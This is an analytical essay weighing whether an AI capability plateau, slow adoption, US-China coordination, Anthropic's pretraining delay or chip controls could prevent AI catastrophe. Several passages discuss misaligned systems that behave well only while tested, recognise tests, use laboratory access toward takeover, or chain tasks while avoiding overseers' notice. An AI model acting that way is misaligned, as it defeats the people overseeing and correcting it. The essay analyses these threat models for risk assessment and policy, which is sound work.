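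The effect of agents is also hard to separate from that of other causes. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But The Rundown AI points out that they also had more computing power available, and that OpenAI's success rates leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Google DeepMind, another leading developer, saw no significant speed-up. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed one unusually good model to more computing and organizational investment.

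A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was giving an interview about a successful series of products. But both could be true, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI to keep a steady pace.

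In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that AI will not suddenly take off by improving itself. Even if he is right, that would not imply a plateau, because steady growth without acceleration would still cross every danger threshold eventually.

### Slowdowns and plateaus

In a slowdown, capabilities keep growing at a lower rate. Nobody knows where the danger thresholds lie on Epoch AI's index. If the lowest were at 210, 36 points above the current record, AI would reach it in about two and a half years at 14 points a year, or in six years at the old rate of 6 points a year. A slowdown of that size would only delay the crossing by about three and a half years.

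Whether a slowdown becomes a plateau depends on the total growth still to come. Suppose the index gains 14 points next year, then 7, then 3.5, halving each year. The gains add up to 28 points, so the index never passes 202 and stays below the threshold. Now suppose the gains are 14, 14/2, 14/3, 14/4 and so on. The first two gains are the same as before and the gains still shrink every year, but their sum has no limit, and the index passes 210 in the seventh year.

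Short stalls are even weaker evidence of a plateau. GPT-4's score of 126 remained the record for almost a year, and the model that beat it in February 2024 scored only 0.3 points higher. Less than ten months later, the record was above 142. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was still the top model when Epoch AI collected its data on September 1, but by November the record was about 11 points higher.

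A single company can also stall while the field moves on. Fortune (2026) described stalled models, missed deadlines and burned-out staff at Google DeepMind in August. By the end of November, Google had launched four models in its new Gemini 4 series.

### Thresholds that AI may already have passed

The misuse threshold is the one most likely to have been crossed already. Bengio and colleagues reported doubts about biological weapons that concerned the models of 2025. The best of those models scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, 19 points below the current record. If the 2025 models were close to the threshold, today's have probably crossed it. A plateau would not remove today's models, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for anyone to download.

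Helping someone end civilization for good takes more capability than helping a novice kill a great many people, and there is no good evidence that current models have that much. Making a dictatorship permanent might take less. A government could use AI to read every citizen's messages and flag disloyal citizens, and current models already read text well.

For conflict, the threshold depends partly on what governments believe. A state might attack a rival's data centers because it expects the rival's next system to be decisive, even if no such system is possible. A plateau would prevent this attack only if the state recognized it in time.

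Judging by Hong's results, AI has probably not reached the threshold for gradual disempowerment. A halt in AI progress today might well come early enough to prevent it, although cheaper chips and better tools could let existing models substitute for many more workers than they can now. How quickly institutions adopt those models is a separate question.

Misaligned systems like the ones OpenAI measured also seem unable to carry out a takeover, because they fail at most tasks that would take a person half a day or more. Suppose a takeover required fifty such tasks in a row. Even a system that succeeded at each one 95% of the time would complete all fifty only about 8% of the time. It could retry a failed step, but some failures would alert its overseers. The success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so this safety margin is shrinking fast. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI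 details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers the acceleration dangerous enough to call for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### How likely a plateau in time is

A plateau would block every route to AI catastrophe only if capabilities stopped growing within the next few years, stayed flat for decades, and remained below the threshold for every route.

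The evidence for a halt is poor. Measured progress is at the top of its trend, developers have found new sources of progress as old ones became expensive, and energy forecasts point to slower growth in computing rather than an end to it. A 5% to 10% chance of a halt seems fair, to allow for a barrier that nobody has noticed or for current methods failing on work that can't be checked quickly. If progress does halt, the chance that it halts below the threshold for every route to catastrophe is perhaps one half, given the doubts about misuse. The probability of the common defeater is therefore roughly 3% to 5%.

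These figures are judgments, and someone who trusts the plateau arguments more could reasonably double them. But even someone who gave a lasting halt a 50% chance would have to halve that to allow for a halt that comes after AI has passed the thresholds. That leaves 25%, which caps the probability of catastrophe at 75%. A 3% to 5% chance of a halt before the thresholds puts the cap at 95% or higher, which is hardly a limit. Cappelen and colleagues' strong optimist, who gives a technical plateau a 90% chance, would need to explain both why progress will stop and why it will stop so soon.

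A plateau matters more as a partial defeater. Takeover and gradual disempowerment probably require more capable systems than today's, so nearly all of the 5% to 10% probability of a plateau would count against them.

A year of flat scores should raise these estimates only a little, since 2023 was nearly such a year. Two or three flat years would be much stronger evidence, if the tests still had room for higher scores and developers were still adding computing power.

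## Slow adoption of AI across society

Even if AI capabilities keep growing, people might take decades to put them to use. An AI system that nobody uses can't run a power grid, advise a general or replace a civil servant. If every route to catastrophe depended on wide use, slow adoption would delay them all and give society time to prepare.

The best-known case for expecting slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They use "normal" to cover even major technologies such as electricity, to which they compare AI. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they expect its economic effects to take decades because so much has to happen outside the laboratory first.

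### From invention to daily use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three kinds of progress. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into applications, which are products for particular tasks. Then people and organizations adopt the applications, and their use gradually spreads, a process called diffusion. Methods can improve suddenly, but applications and adoption have their own speed limits.

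AI applications take time to develop because developers often have to learn from the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on roads, where mistakes can kill people. Organizations also leave much of what they know unwritten, so developers may have to learn it one industry, or even one company, at a time.

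Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. Newer models are harder to check, as hospitals found with a tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors who had spotted the sepsis themselves.

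Electricity shows how long the whole process can take. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for productivity. Factories gained much only after owners rearranged the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

If AI follows a similar course, regulators, courts and employers will encounter its problems while the problems are still small. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it, so society has many chances to intervene between development and deployment.

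They present this picture as the median outcome and give no probabilities, because they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating AI risk numerically. But we can infer little from a median about how likely fast adoption is. Two people who agree on a median of thirty years could still disagree widely about how much protection slow adoption offers, if one gives a 5% chance that adoption will take less than ten years and the other gives 30%.

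### Adoption in 2026

A quarter of American business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. The overall share was 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The Bureau then broadened its question to cover any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. On the new question, it has risen by about 7 percentage points in a year.

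New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. If AI follows this curve at its current rate, half of American businesses will use it by about 2029 and 90% by about 2034. That would be faster than the spread of electricity, but these figures include businesses that use AI for only a single minor task.

Measures of how much people use AI are lower. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 16% of American employees used AI daily in August 2026, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. Daily use was 10% a year earlier, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). The executives averaged only 1.5 hours of AI use a week, and nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms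 over the previous three years.

AI's effect on profits has been similarly slow to appear. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 80% of respondents said that AI had made them more productive, but only 37% reported any effect on their organization's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Factory owners who installed electric motors but left the layout unchanged had a similar experience. Use of AI agents is growing faster at large companies, 40% of which are now rolling them out beyond the pilot stage, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies the share has stayed at 22%.

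Consumers can adopt AI without reorganizing anything. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against inferring too much from such numbers, since many people try a product without changing their habits. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Still, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that within weeks of Muse's launch, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one instruction a week.

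Workplace evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast, but personal agents show that use can spread quickly where no organization impedes it.

### Attackers who need no organization

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic forecast but not the reassurance about risk. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), he notes that economic growth is average, unemployment is under 5%, and employment and wages are rising even for radiologists, whose jobs recently seemed vulnerable. He then asks what happens if the "normal" view is wrong. He worries partly about the use of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Every general-purpose technology brings new risks, but he thinks AI is unusual because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't expect.

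In a 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They say their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and on society's resilience (its ability to withstand and recover from harm), and that it never depended on slow diffusion.

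This concession shows that slow adoption would not block every route to catastrophe. Terrorist groups don't face the procurement processes and regulation that slow adoption elsewhere. Even if few people in ordinary professions use AI, and only one in a hundred would-be attackers learns to use it well, that one attacker could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Slow adoption may even make misuse more dangerous, because most defenders belong to organizations. A hospital that wants to use AI to find flaws in its computer systems must choose a product, pay for it, test it and train its staff, while an attacker can download a model and start the same day. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies have weak defenses, and that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones.

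Misuse by governments is a partial exception. To watch a whole population, a ministry has to connect its databases and get thousands of officials to use the new system, which takes time. But a determined ruler can order people to adopt it.

### Laboratories as the first heavy users

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the adoption argument to misalignment. They argue that an organization will want to see a system work reliably on less important decisions before trusting it with important ones. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory.

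A trial period would catch a system that misunderstands its instructions, but is less likely to catch one that understands them and behaves well only while people are checking. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can use AI to detect it and can examine a system's inner workings. But a trial period is less useful if the system can detect that it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognize tests.

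A trial period also depends on gradual adoption, but AI companies have adopted AI quickly. Google and OpenAI already use it heavily in their own coding and research. These companies know the tools better than anyone, can redesign their work around them, and need no outside approval to use a model internally. The wider technology industry is also well ahead, and 44% of its employees use AI daily, according to Gallup's survey.

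When a company uses one model to help build the next, it is already deploying that model, and the stakes are high because the model may have access to the company's code, its computing power and the training of its successor. A misaligned system could use that access to do serious damage while most of the economy was still running pilot projects.

Slow adoption elsewhere would still help somewhat, because a system trying to take over would find fewer automated factories to run and fewer officials who depended on AI advice. It would have to build up influence that it would already have in a more automated world. But banks, utilities and governments already run on networked computers, so it could attack them whether or not they had adopted AI.

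### Armies under rivalry

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that need separate analysis. Their argument therefore gives no direct reason to expect slow adoption to prevent a war between powers armed with AI.

Their reasons for expecting civilian caution also apply poorly to armies. They point out that careless self-driving car companies did badly. Cruise lost its license and fell behind its more cautious competitor Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But no regulator can take away an army's license, and military secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to learn about failures.

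Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that civilian AI resembles nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. An accident at a power station harms the country that built it, and public opposition held the industry back in many countries, whereas nuclear weapons led to an arms race. But the same comparison suggests that military AI could spread much faster.

Militaries have adopted new technology both slowly and quickly. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a nuclear command system until 2019, long after others had given them up. But Germany launched its first dreadnought-type battleship only two years after Britain launched *Dreadnought* in 1906 and made older battleships obsolete. Militaries seem to change slowly when nothing forces them to and quickly when a rival has something new. Commanders also have reason to be cautious, since a new weapon that fails in battle is worse than an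 old one that works, but this matters less to them if they think they will lose by waiting.

Differences in adoption speed could also cause a conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that countries vary greatly in how well they spread new technology through their economies, and that this strongly affects their power. A government that saw a rival adopting AI much faster might act before the gap grew.

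### Disempowerment at a slow pace

Gradual disempowerment depends on wide adoption more than any other route does, since people lose their leverage only as AI takes over their work. So far, AI has taken over hardly any of that work. In the Census Bureau's survey of late 2025 and early 2026, which Tabarrok summarizes, 95.7% of businesses said that AI had not changed their total employment, and the rest were about evenly split between increases and decreases. Lichtenberg reports 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, a tiny number compared with an American workforce of more than 150 million.

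But slow adoption only delays this route. Each firm or agency that replaces people with AI moves society a little further along it, even if these replacements happen slowly. If the share of a government's revenue that comes from taxing people's work falls from 80% to 20%, the government ends up with much less financial reason to care about its workers, whether the fall takes five years or thirty.

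The extra twenty-five years would help if people used them. With an election every four years, voters would get seven chances to change course instead of one. They could tax machines, share out ownership of them, or reserve some decisions for people by law. But the slow decline would also be easier to ignore, because the share would fall by only 8 points between elections. Voters would also have less leverage at each election than at the one before.

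Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI because more and more jobs will consist of instructing and supervising it. They think market forces will encourage this, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. This is plausible while AI makes errors that people can catch, but once a system makes fewer mistakes than its supervisor, the same market forces give companies a reason to remove the supervisor.

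They take slow harms such as inequality, concentration of power, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy seriously, but consider them unlikely to be existential. The Industrial Revolution gives some support for that view. It brought terrible working conditions, and over several decades societies responded with unions, labor laws and wider voting rights. But factory owners needed their workers, so workers could press their demands by striking. If AI does the work, people may have plenty of time to respond but little power to force changes.

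### How long adoption could stay slow

More capable AI could remove some of the barriers to its own adoption. To adopt AI, companies need to build software that connects it to their records, write down procedures that exist only in employees' heads, and train their staff. AI agents could do much of this work. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build what they needed with AI coding tools.

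Other barriers have little to do with capability. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernizing. Making AI more intelligent does not by itself change liability laws or lead professional bodies to give up their licensing rules. New companies can avoid some of the delay by organizing around AI from the start, and competition may then force older ones to follow, though this would happen faster in advertising than in surgery.

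Thompson also worries that AI might begin to improve itself and outpace everyone's ability to adapt. He cites Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that AI will reach this point by 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that better technical design can't overcome barriers outside the system, though they acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives. Even on their account, slow adoption offers decades of delay, and they make no prediction about what follows the world of advanced AI they describe.

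A 60% chance that AI will take more than ten years to do most of the work in rich economies seems reasonable. The surveys point to slow change, but most of them measure how organizations use today's AI, and agents are improving quickly. For illustration, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if adoption is fast and 20% if it is slow, because slow adoption would still leave misuse, a takeover that starts in a laboratory, and war possible. The total is then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 20%, or 24%. If slow adoption blocked every route, the total would be 12%. Raising the chance of slow adoption from 60% to 80% would lower the total only from 24% to 22%.

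## Strong global coordination

Slow adoption doesn't limit what AI companies can develop. Governments could limit development directly by agreeing on how capable AI systems may be. A strict enough agreement would create a plateau in capabilities even without a scientific barrier. Most of the agreements that governments discuss are much weaker.

### From a hotline to a ban

The weakest kind of agreement sets up an incident hotline. One government can use it to warn another that an AI system has escaped, or that a cyberattack came from a malfunction. This mainly makes conflict less likely, because a government has less reason to retaliate against an accident. It might also help two countries shut down an escaped system together. But a hotline can't stop a terrorist from making a pathogen, and it wouldn't help with gradual disempowerment because no single event would prompt a call.

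Governments could go further by agreeing on shared safety rules that require tests before release, safeguards against misuse, and a human decision before an AI system launches an attack. Good rules would reduce the risk from misalignment, misuse and conflict, though less so if models can recognize the tests. They would hardly affect gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any unsafe system. For example, a company could replace its entire staff with well-tested AI without breaking a safety rule.

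A capability ceiling bans AI systems above a certain level of capability. Like a plateau in AI capabilities, it blocks every route to catastrophe only if it is below the lowest level at which any route becomes dangerous. Negotiators can choose where to set the ceiling, but nobody can tell them what that lowest level is. They will also want to set the ceiling high, because the most capable permitted systems will be the most profitable.

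A full ban would avoid some of this haggling. Cappelen and colleagues worry that a rule allowing current systems but forbidding better ones would be vague. They consider two more radical bans, one on all machine learning and one on artificial computation in general, including programming languages. Either ban would keep AI below every threshold if people also stopped using existing models. But many models have copies on private computers, so even a full ban would leave some risk of misuse.

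### Obstacles to a cultural plateau

In their "cultural plateau" survival story, Cappelen and colleagues look for a ban that would be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody would have a reason to abandon it. Governments might enforce it by treaty, as with chemical weapons, or a taboo might develop like the one against human cloning. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to such a ban.

People disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's survival. Cappelen and colleagues quote an interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that there was no emergency yet, only "a line on a graph" that he and a few others believed in. Opinion has moved since then. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban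 on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. But governments would have to give up far more to enact a ban than people did to sign the statement.

The second obstacle is the temptation to keep building AI, because it makes money and many engineers want to build better systems for their own sake. Cappelen and colleagues add that there may be points of no return, after which people depend on AI too heavily to resist more of it. Slow adoption would help, since a country that has barely reorganized around AI can more easily give up further progress.

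Even governments that agree about the danger may be stuck in a race, because each one gets the benefits of its own AI program while everyone shares the risk. Suppose two governments each value a lead in AI as much as they would value removing 15 percentage points of catastrophic risk, and dislike being behind just as much. Each program that continues adds 10 points of risk for both countries. If only one continues, it ends up 5 points better off than if both had stopped, and the other ends up 25 points worse off. If both continue, neither gets a lead and both are 20 points worse off. Each government therefore does better by continuing, whatever the other does.

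If each program added 20 points of risk instead, each government would do better by stopping, even if the other went on. So enough agreement about the danger could end the race without a treaty. This assumes that each program adds its own share of risk. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying superintelligence would come without him. Anyone who believes that will think their own program adds almost no risk, and can keep going however frightened they are.

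### Reflection and persuasion

Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways past these obstacles. The first is reflection, in which governments conclude after a long public debate that extremely powerful AI is too dangerous to build. The paper's precedent is the end of chattel slavery, an encouraging example of people giving up something profitable. But Brazil abolished slavery 55 years after Britain passed its abolition law, and AI companies are unlikely to hold off on building such systems for that long.

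Rulers might also reflect selfishly and ban further AI development because it could upset an order that favors them. This seems easier to imagine, but they would have strong reason to keep the AI they use to watch their own citizens, so the ban might not prevent misuse by governments.

On the second path, AI systems persuade people to ban AI research. Cappelen and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Peter Salib that AI systems will not want to improve themselves. But an AI able to persuade every major government would already have a dangerous ability. People would also have good reason to distrust its advice, even if the advice was right.

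### Accidents as a cause of bans

The third path is an accident that frightens people into action. It could settle the argument about whether AI is dangerous and help rivals coordinate by giving them an obvious thing to ban.

Larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen. Suppose, for illustration, that the next decade has a 50% chance of an AI accident that kills dozens of people, a 10% chance of one that kills tens of thousands, and a 1% chance of one that kills a hundred million. Suppose also that these accidents would lead to a ban 1%, 20% and 80% of the time, respectively. They would then add 0.5, 2 and 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a ban, for a total of about 3%, most of it from the middle-sized accident.

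Cappelen and colleagues say that, however large the accident, AI must clearly have caused it and there must be no easy fix. People will be tempted to blame a human operator, or to think that engineers can remove the fault. Cappelen and colleagues add that a near-accident might be enough, or even a fake one staged by people who want a ban.

Their historical examples give mixed support. The Hindenburg fire of 1937 ended passenger travel by airship, but airplanes were about to take over the same routes, so travelers gave up very little. Nuclear power is a better test because it had no perfect substitute. Cappelen and colleagues say that nobody has built an American nuclear plant from scratch since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. This is true only of new sites, since two new reactors started up at the existing Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. American utilities had also begun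 canceling orders before the accident, as costs rose. Countries also reacted differently to the Fukushima disaster of 2011, with Germany closing its reactors while China kept building them.

A ban on AI would have to include the countries that react like China. People would also have to resist the temptation to tolerate AI's harms as they tolerate those of cars, which kill over a million people a year, and air pollution, which kills about seven million. Cappelen and colleagues cite these as cases where enormous harm has not led to a ban. Both harms build up in small increments and come with things people want every day, as would gradual disempowerment.

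Accidents also tend to produce narrow rules. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that after an accident, rivals might agree to ban the specific capability that caused it. A narrow ban would be easier to agree on, but a ban on AI that designs viruses, for example, would do nothing to prevent a takeover or a war. An accident would lead to a common defeater only if people drew a much broader lesson from it than they usually do.

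### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about misaligned AI, have described what a broad ban could look like. They start from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. An earlier paper by others, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

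The new draft forbids anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how close that is, the draft also bans work that leads toward it. The authors would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They limit the amount of computing instead, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training:

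| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and it may use only methods from an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum, and 50 to 100 models had already exceeded that maximum by mid-2025. Governments would inspect all large groups of AI chips to check compliance.

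A limit on computing gets weaker as programmers learn to do more with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve in five years what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. To hold capabilities steady, governments would have to lower the maximum from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹, a level the draft leaves unmonitored. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers.

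The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. A technical body could tighten the limits in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless the council agreed. The vetoes make it easier for both powers to sign, but they also let either one block a lower limit. If research continued in secret, the ceiling on capabilities would rise every year unless the limit was lowered.

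Enforcement starts with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions against countries that stay outside or cheat. If those fail, members may disrupt the offending project by other means, which risks surveillance and war. The halt would last until experts agree on how to align superintelligence, possibly for decades.

Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because of misalignment, but they argue that it would also help against misuse, mass unemployment and conflict between states. This seems mostly right, since all of these get worse with more capable AI. The argument is weakest for AI that already exists. They say that once someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments must control its use as well as limit training, but their draft concentrates on training. In November 2025 they thought the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted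 it at once. A year of fast progress has made that less certain, especially for misuse.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a much fuller case for the danger than for a treaty as the best response or for immediate action. Scher and colleagues fill part of this gap by arguing that waiting lets chips spread to more places, gives states time to build secret facilities, and risks passing a threshold nobody foresaw.

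### Two treaties the Soviet Union signed

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but provides for no inspections. It then secretly expanded its germ weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted this in 1992.

In 1991 the same Soviet government signed START I, an agreement with the United States to cut long-range nuclear weapons. According to Scher and colleagues, each side had to phase out more than four thousand warheads, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia took over its obligations and met them.

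One obvious difference between START I and the Biological Weapons Convention is that only START I provided for inspections, though the end of the Cold War also helped it. Missiles are also large and easy to count, while a germ laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. Training a leading AI model currently takes thousands of specialized chips in one place or closely linked, so monitoring it is more like counting missiles. As the required computing falls, training will become harder to detect, as germ weapons work is now.

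START I could also work despite mistakes, because a few hidden warheads would have changed little when each side kept thousands. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and people generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues argue that a ban on superintelligence could not withstand even one such failure.

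### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two militaries were to sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

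The channel is a hotline in the sense above, but it is unfinished. Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for it. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

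Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could grow into shared safety rules. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

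The nearest thing to a result so far is an agreement on military AI. Bessent said on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports him saying that American companies must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. If both armies honor it, it will keep machines from starting a war by escalating before anyone can intervene. But giving an officer ten seconds to approve an AI's recommendation would still count as human participation, and a government that fears falling behind can still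 decide to strike first.

On this record, the chance that the two countries agree on a capability ceiling within the next three years seems to be about 10%. Their leaders are talking, and a bad accident could change their minds quickly, but one of them openly rejects limits. Perhaps half of such agreements would set the ceiling low enough, and be enforced well enough, to block every route except misuse of existing models. The chance of an agreement that does this is therefore about 5%. People who expect a large but survivable AI disaster soon could reasonably give an estimate several times higher.

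### One company acting alone

A company can slow down without waiting for any government. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

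The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can start the January run with better methods, and because its competitors have not stopped.

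A shorter pause could have more effect if it came before a new model is used to develop more capable ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model this way. Lifland estimates that if this wait continued throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimated delays come from a model with wide uncertainty, and they depend on AI doing much of the work of improving AI.

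Readers of StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up. One asked whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another explained that Anthropic would not stop altogether because, if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it and a 60% chance when someone else does, stopping alone doubles the risk. The arithmetic is correct, but any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, even though they can't all be right about being more careful.

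In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He supports coordination with China, but most of his proposals concern American law. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if China was determined to race.

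Their disagreement depends mostly on how long it takes to learn to build superintelligence safely. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps two years into a joint American and Chinese pause. American companies and lawmakers could provide a few extra months, if that is enough. If the work takes ten years, a pause by the United States and China would not be enough unless they also stopped everyone else.

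## Control of advanced chips

Governments that agreed to stop AI development could hold back everyone else by controlling the supply of AI chips. Training a leading model takes a great many chips, and very few companies can make them. All four routes to catastrophe depend on capable AI, so a limit on chips could in principle weaken them all.

AI development needs computing power, data and algorithms. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is the easiest of the three to govern. It is detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts and fills an industrial building. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. An algorithm is much harder to withhold once it is published, as the American government found in the 1970s when it tried to restrict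 the RSA encryption method. Computing power is also quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, a handful of firms dominate chip production.

Controls could leave ordinary electronics alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centers.

### From lithography machines to data centers

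Production starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Lithography is therefore a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can restrict everyone who depends on it.

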